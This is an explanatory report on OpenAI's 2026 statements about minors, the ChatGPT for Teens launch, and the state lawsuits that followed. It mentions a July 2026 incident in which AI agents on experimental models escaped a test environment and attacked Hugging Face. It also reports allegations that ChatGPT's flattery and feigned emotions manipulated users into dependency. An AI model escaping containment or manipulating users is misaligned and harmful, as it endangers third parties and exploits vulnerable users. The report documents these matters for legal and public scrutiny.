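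OpenAI then said that its safeguards direct people to "real-world resources and trusted human contacts". The resources are mainly crisis lines. The contacts could be someone an adult user has named in ChatGPT's settings, a parent who receives an alert, or a relative, such as a sister, whom ChatGPT suggests calling. A named contact can hear about a crisis even if the user tells nobody, whereas a suggestion to call someone only helps if the user acts on it. OpenAI did not say which kind of contact it meant, and The Next Web noted that the company gave no dates or details.

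In the next sentence, OpenAI stated the principle that "kids should be treated like kids" and gave three examples, starting with age prediction. OpenAI said, correctly, that it had built the software, but did not say how well it works.

The parental tools are the controls from September 2025, which OpenAI described in two different ways in June 2026. On 1 June, replying to Florida's lawsuit, it told NPR that it was giving parents tools to "monitor their kids' use of AI", according to Waagmeester. By 13 June it was saying that the tools were there to "guide their children's use of AI". The second description is more accurate, because parents cannot read the conversations or follow what their children are doing. A parent who heard the first could have expected much more than the controls provide, and deception cases are often about this sort of gap, though the change in wording may have been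 a matter of style.

OpenAI's last example was that it had "disallowed advertising that targets kids". This is narrower than its January promise to show no ads at all to users it knows or predicts are minors. A ban on targeting would still let a 14-year-old see an ad for running shoes, as long as the advertiser was not aiming at her. If OpenAI meant its January promise, it should have repeated it. A state would want to know which rule OpenAI's advertising staff follow.

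In its reply to Florida, OpenAI had also claimed that ChatGPT gives the more protective version to anyone whose age it is "not confident" about. The parts of the June statement that reporters quoted do not include this claim. It is the boldest of the company's promises about minors and the easiest for an outsider to test, and researchers tested it that September.

The published versions of OpenAI's statement do not mention seniors. The Associated Press printed the most but quoted the statement only "in part", so OpenAI may have said something about older users that no reporter used. Miller's account comes closest, with a paraphrase about protecting "vulnerable children and adults". That phrase covers adults of any age, and all the age-specific measures OpenAI named were for minors.

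The statement also left out most of the subpoena's other subjects, including sycophancy, engagement and the handling of health data. OpenAI chose to talk about children, the group for which it had the most work to point to. A press statement is not a legal response, though, and lawyers usually advise a company under investigation to say little.

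## ChatGPT for Teens and the state lawsuits, July to December 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, about two months after it received the subpoena. The launch gave the under-18 version of ChatGPT a name, new tools for schoolwork and stricter rules on emotional attachment. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, followed by Texas on 23 October and California and Oregon in mid-November. Including Florida, at least twelve states have sued.

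### What the new version added

Users enter ChatGPT for Teens automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17, or if OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The service covers free and paid personal accounts. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) reported that the worldwide rollout began on the day of the announcement and was due to be complete in Australia by 8 September.

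Much of the announcement is about homework. Study Mode, which already existed, responds with guiding questions and small steps instead of a finished answer. OpenAI added a reminder that steers teenagers towards Study Mode when they seem to be trying to avoid an assignment. A teenager or a parent can also set Study Hours, during which Study Mode is on by default. OpenAI reported promising early gains in student performance but gave no figures in the announcement. These tools may help the company in court, since harm to critical thinking is among the complaints in the October lawsuits.

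The rules on attachment are more relevant to the deaths. Under OpenAI's December 2025 rules, ChatGPT had to take extra care with romantic roleplay. Under the updated rules, it should not use any romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. If a 14-year-old writes that she missed ChatGPT while at school, it should not reply that it missed her too. The teenage version also has break reminders, regular cues that ChatGPT is an AI, and a warning about sharing private images. But teenagers can choose from several voices, and choosing one may make the chatbot feel more like a friend to a lonely teenager.

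Parents with linked accounts can still set quiet hours, manage some settings and receive alerts in what OpenAI calls "limited high-risk situations". OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders. Linking remains voluntary, so a teenager can have the new protections while her parents receive no alerts. The table shows how this works for a 14-year-old.

| What she does | Does she get the teenage version? | Can a parent get an alert? |
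|---|---|---|
| Gives her real age and links a parent's account | Yes | Yes |
| Gives her real age but links no account | Yes | No |
| Says she is 19, links no account, and the software predicts that she is under 18 | Yes | No |
| Says she is 19, links no account, and the software takes her for an adult | No | No |

OpenAI also began publishing under-18 test results in its system cards, the documents that describe a model's capabilities and risks. The tests use difficult cases about self-harm, eating disorders, violence, sexual content and age-restricted goods. This partly meets the attorneys general's December 2025 request for public safety testing. But tests of a model's answers cannot show whether the age software correctly identifies users under 18 or whether an alert reaches a parent.

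ChatGPT answers teenagers who bring up suicide, and not answering them would be dangerous. When the Youth AI Safety Institute tested it after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, 77 per cent of its replies about suicide and self-harm named a crisis line. Fortune's headline on the Associated Press report by Ortutay (2026), *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*, therefore overstates the restriction on suicide.

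### Oregon's claim about missing alerts

Oregon's lawyers allege that the stronger safeguards are easy to bypass. They also say that ChatGPT for Teens did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or mental health, as OPB reported.

The second allegation could describe a serious failure or a system working as OpenAI intended. If a student asked about suicide rates for a health class, an alert to her mother would be a false alarm. OpenAI had promised to contact parents when its reviewers saw signs of acute distress, not whenever a teenager asked about suicide. It had also warned that alerts might not start until a few hours after a family linked its accounts. The court will need to know what the young user wrote, whether the account was linked and for how long, and whether anybody at OpenAI reviewed the messages.

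Oregon's best argument may be about eating disorders, because OpenAI had announced alerts for them only three months earlier. A parent who read the announcement would expect an alert if her daughter described starving herself.

Other tests support the claim that the safeguards are easy to bypass. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's September test, a false date of birth alone kept every account in the adult version. The evidence on the alerts is thinner and mixed. Ersoz and colleagues, testing an earlier version, saw some alerts arrive within minutes, while Nelson's repeated attempts produced none.

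OpenAI did not immediately answer OPB's request for comment. After the October lawsuits, it had said it would keep working with experts on safeguards "such as parental controls, break reminders, and age-appropriate model protections". That statement does not address whether OpenAI should have sent an alert in Oregon's tests.

This dispute matters for the rest of the litigation because it concerns the product as it was in the autumn of 2026. In June, OpenAI had defended only "today's ChatGPT". If Oregon can show that the newest protections also fail, the company will find it harder to argue that it has already fixed the problem and that a court order is unnecessary.

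### The example of Meta

In August 2026 Meta settled claims by state attorneys general that it had designed its products to be addictive to children. Bernard and Hendrix wrote that the settlement may only have "whetted the appetite" of the states. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, the Platformer article, puts the settlement at up to $18 billion, while *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the AI lawsuit blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, gives $16.7 billion. "Up to" suggests that part of the money depends on later events, which could explain the difference.

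New Mexico's separate case against Meta is the closer model for the suits against OpenAI. The state argued that Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children while knowing they were not. It did not need to prove that Instagram had made a particular child ill. A jury and a judge awarded the state a total of $942 million. The day after the jury's verdict, a Los Angeles jury accepted a different argument, finding Meta and YouTube liable for negligently designing addictive platforms.

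The comparison has limits, because a settlement is not a court ruling and binds only those who signed it. Meta's products had also been popular with teenagers for more than a decade, which gave researchers and whistleblowers time to gather evidence, whereas ChatGPT is only four years old. On the other hand, OpenAI's own model writes ChatGPT's replies, while most of what teenagers see on Instagram comes from other users.

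### Eight lawsuits on one day

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. The states coordinated the suits, used the same outside lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix. Filing separately costs more and risks inconsistent rulings, but it lets each state put its case to a local judge and jury and requires OpenAI to win eight separate cases.

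Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, Steven Blankinship, recommended hiring the law firm Kibler Fowler & Cave for "this investigation of OpenAI and any resulting litigation". The firm would work for a contingent fee, so its pay would depend on the outcome. Blankinship called the arrangement cost effective and in the public interest. It lets a small office take on a very rich company, but it may also give the lawyers a reason to prefer a large payment to a better product for teenagers, unless the attorney general keeps firm control of any settlement talks.

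Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and Platformer saw signs of partisanship in the filings. The litigation looks less partisan when the other suits are included. Of the twelve states now suing, Arizona, California and Oregon have Democratic attorneys general, and Democrats from New York and Colorado reportedly help lead the multistate investigation.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. They emphasise statements to parents, but also say the company falsely described ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable for everyone. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reported that Iowa also accuses OpenAI of failing to give proper warnings or restrict use, particularly by minors. Iowa supports this partly with lawsuits that bereaved parents had already brought. Those lawsuits are also only allegations,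 so Iowa will need its own evidence before trial.

The states also describe OpenAI's nonprofit status and its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research as parts of a façade of safety. It should be easy to check whether OpenAI kept the pledge. It is less clear that the pledge misled consumers in a way that mattered to them, since few parents probably chose a chatbot because of how the company allocated its computing power.

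The states also object to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app. The rating may be the only safety information a parent sees in an app store, so it could be OpenAI's most widely read safety statement. The 12+ rating is also awkward for OpenAI because its own rules set the minimum age at 13. The company could reply that a rating describes the content an app is meant to contain, and that nobody could rate every answer a chatbot might give. A state would then ask why OpenAI did not choose a higher rating.

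**Sycophancy.** According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states treat some OpenAI models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. Florida alleges much the same. Here too, the states will probably need internal records to show that the flattery was deliberate and not a training mistake. They say whistleblowers and internal watchdogs had given OpenAI reason to know of the dangers, which suggests they expect to find support from those sources.

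**Children's data.** The states allege that OpenAI collected and used children's data without proper consent and did too little to find out which users were children. Montana also brings a claim under its privacy law. A day earlier, a mother and her two children had filed a proposed class action in federal court over OpenAI's acquisition of children's data. The states' two allegations conflict, because to identify children OpenAI has to analyse everybody's account more closely, as its age prediction software does, or collect identity documents. It could reduce the conflict by using the information only to estimate age and deleting it soon afterwards.

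### The laws and the remedies

All eight states rely on consumer protection law. Nebraska invokes its Consumer Protection Act, its Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act and its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). The third is the most relevant to teenagers because it covers how a company designs an online service for children, as well as what the company says about it.

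The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Platformer, citing Reuters, reported that they also made a more unusual request for a ban on OpenAI's work on self-improving models unless the company can guarantee that the models are "aligned with human values". A judge would struggle to enforce such a ban because a court order has to tell a company clearly what it must do, and people disagree about human values and researchers have no accepted test for whether a model is aligned with them.

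This demand reflects alarm over an incident in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The demand has little to do with teenagers. Iowa has a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. The incident may help the states persuade a jury that OpenAI's safety assurances are generally unreliable. It could also draw attention away from what ChatGPT says to a 14-year-old, since it provides no evidence about that.

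When Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced the suits, she quoted Sam Altman, who had recently told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Bird said that she and her colleagues refused to accept that. Altman's remark sounds callous beside a child's death, but an unfairness test also involves weighing injury against benefit. The test usually also considers whether people could reasonably have avoided the injury, which weakens Altman's argument because a 13-year-old did not agree to bear the risk for everyone else.

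*States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), a wire report carried by AsiaOne, says the states accuse OpenAI of deceiving adults as well as hurting children. Some of the alleged harms, such as bad medical and tax advice, could badly affect older users, but none of the reported claims is specific to them. Users' age could still affect how much OpenAI pays in some states. Iowa, for example, allows an extra penalty of up to $5,000 for each consumer fraud against someone aged 65 or over.

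### Texas and California

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI and Altman personally in Collin County on 23 October. He brought one count under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and one under the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). Texas says OpenAI offered content unsuitable for children without adequate age checks. It also says ChatGPT "falsely represents itself as having human emotions" to win users' trust and keep them engaged.

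Under the new rules for teenagers, in effect since August, ChatGPT should not imply to a teenager that it has feelings. If it follows the rule, Texas will have to support that last claim mostly with older conversations or with what ChatGPT tells adults.

*Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reported that Paxton wants up to $10,000 per violation and an order barring minors from ChatGPT. He also wants a court-appointed expert to approve new models. Florida had asked for a similar ban in September. Oregon instead wants OpenAI to make ChatGPT safer for teenagers. OpenAI could comply with both kinds of order by treating each state differently, but a national settlement would require choosing between them.

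Paxton was in a close race for the US Senate when he sued. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, pointed out that Elon Musk, who competes with Altman in AI, was funding Paxton's campaign. That is a good reason to read the press release sceptically, but its claims may still be true, and other attorneys general without that connection have made similar ones.

In California's suit, by contrast, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that this led to the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct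 that interferes with the rights of the community as a whole. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) described the central charges as deceptive safety claims and the development of models that could put the public at risk.

Bonta had been writing to OpenAI about children since September 2025, so it is a little surprising that his first suit against the company is about cybersecurity. He may prefer to address the harm to children through the multistate investigation or another suit.

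### Oregon's demand for $2 billion

Oregon's suit focuses much more on children. Dan Rayfield filed the 53-page complaint in Multnomah County on 17 November as part of a wider campaign on child safety. He accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe for children and of wilfully violating the state's Unlawful Trade Practices Act. When announcing the suit, his department also said that ChatGPT had been linked to violence by children against other people, as Duncan reported.

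The state wants stronger safeguards and at least $2.035 billion. Oregon's act allows a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each wilful violation, so 81,400 violations could bring that sum, or roughly one for every three Oregonians aged 13 to 17. Oregon may not have calculated the figure this way, and OPB described the money as damages to compensate residents. Still, a state of about four million people could reach $2 billion in penalties without an implausibly large number of violations.

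New Mexico, which has about half as many people as Oregon, won $942 million from Meta after persuading a jury. Oregon is asking for a similar amount per resident but has only filed a complaint.

Rayfield's statement that OpenAI's platform "is encouraging kids to commit suicide" goes further than the public evidence. Some published conversations show ChatGPT validating suicidal thoughts, and OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can fail in long exchanges. But OpenAI has also said that the chatbot told Adam Raine more than 100 times to seek help. A product that usually discourages suicide but sometimes does the opposite can be dangerous enough to justify a lawsuit, but "encouraging" doesn't describe its usual behavior.

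The department also cited "multiple studies" showing that ChatGPT exposes children to harmful messages. The best-known, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, dates from summer 2025 and used questions its researchers wrote to test for harmful responses. Oregon will need newer tests to win an order about the current product, so its allegation about the missing alerts is more useful than the older research.

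### OpenAI's answer in public

After the October suits, OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lacked. It conceded that no system could be perfect, as *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported. The company also said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

The experiment by Mock and colleagues gives some support to the comparison with competitors. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest failure rate of the 18 configurations when none had special instructions for teenagers. But that rate, 14 per cent, could still be too high for a suicidal child. A state has to show only that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT or treated them unfairly, not that ChatGPT is worse than its rivals.

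The request for industry-wide rules is reasonable. If only OpenAI had to restrict teenagers, some would move to chatbots with weaker protections. But this argument suits a legislature better than a judge, who has to decide the case against the company in front of her.

### Free speech

Platformer expected OpenAI to raise a First Amendment defense, as Meta did, and argue that ChatGPT's output is protected speech. The amendment limits what governments can do about speech, including through lawsuits by attorneys general. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's replies express choices it made in training, or that users have a right to receive the information.

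The argument does little against the deception claims, because those concern what OpenAI said in its marketing and safety pages, and the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial statements. It is more promising against an order that dictates how ChatGPT must answer, and most promising against the bans on use by minors that Texas and Florida want. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check ages. A total ban on minors using ChatGPT looks closer to the California law, because it would block help with algebra and history as well as harmful material.

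Courts have barely begun to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, issued a preliminary ruling in a suit against Character Technologies over a 14-year-old's death. She declined to accept that the chatbot's output was speech. Her ruling does not bind the state courts that will hear these cases.

### The law that protects platforms

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provides. If a user posts a defamatory comment on Facebook, the victim can generally sue the user but not Facebook. OpenAI raised this defence against the Raines in November 2025.

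Section 230 fits ChatGPT badly because it does not protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating the information, and OpenAI's model composes each reply. OpenAI could answer that the model learned from other people's text and responds to users' prompts. That argument might help when ChatGPT quotes a web page word for word, but it is hard to see how it covers a new sentence telling a teenager that nobody else understands him. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote section 230, have said that it does not cover generative AI, though judges need not follow what legislators say years later.

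Like the free speech defence, this defence is weakest against the claims on which the states have spent most of their effort. A slogan on OpenAI's website about keeping teenagers safe is OpenAI's own statement under any reading of the law.

### Causation and later improvements

OpenAI is also likely to argue that people who came to harm were already in crisis. How much this helps depends on whether a state seeks penalties or compensation. A civil penalty punishes the violation, so Oregon could collect one without tracing any injury to ChatGPT. To win compensation for residents, it would have to show what they lost and why, and the company's evidence about other causes would be relevant. Oregon's descriptions of the $2.035 billion are consistent with both penalties and compensation.

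OpenAI will probably also point to the protections it has added over the past year. Courts in most states restrict the argument that an improvement, such as the rule against the chatbot claiming to have feelings, proves the earlier version was defective, because allowing it would discourage companies from fixing their products. The states may still be able to use an improvement for another purpose, such as showing that a safer design was possible if OpenAI denies it.

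So far judges have ruled mainly on where and when the cases over ChatGPT should proceed. The San Francisco Superior Court's order of February 2026 grouped and paused private suits, and the September ruling in Florida's case sent it back to state court. Neither decided whether OpenAI's defences are valid. The Florida ruling suggests that the company may have trouble moving the other states' claims about children's data to federal court, if it tries.

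### Where the multistate investigation stands

In mid-October, Platformer described the New York-led investigation as still under way and repeated the doubtful figure of 42 states. OpenAI said in June that it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law, but how many documents the states have received since then is unknown. Neither the text of the subpoena nor a list of the coalition's members is public.

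It is therefore impossible to say how many of the twelve states now in court also belong to the coalition. The October group's members already had their own ways of working together, which is the best clue available about that group. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) shows that six of the eight had signed Iowa's August letter about the Hugging Face attack, and Blankinship's request for outside lawyers referred to an investigation by Iowa. They could still have joined New York's group too. West Virginia would be a natural member because it had helped lead the December 2025 letter on sycophancy.

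ConsumerAffairs reported, without citing a source, that California helps lead the investigation. California's November suit doesn't confirm or contradict this, because a state can sue over one subject while investigating another with other states.

The October suits do not appear to use documents obtained through the subpoena. The reported evidence consists of OpenAI's public statements and admissions, whistleblowers' accounts and earlier lawsuits. The eight states may have had no access to the subpoenaed documents, OpenAI may not yet have produced the useful ones, or a confidentiality agreement may have kept them out of a public filing.

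OpenAI's share offering may still make some of this public. The company filed for it confidentially, as Stan (2026) noted in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, and federal rules require such a company to publish its papers at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Those papers would clearly have to cover the risks from twelve state lawsuits, one of them for more than $2 billion, and the lawyers would find it difficult to describe the lawsuits without mentioning the investigation.

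The lawsuits may also make more information public than the investigation does. Documents that a company gives investigators can stay confidential for years, but a trial is public, and a judge must approve sealing an exhibit. If one of the twelve cases goes to trial, parents could read OpenAI's internal discussion of teenage users before the coalition announces anything.
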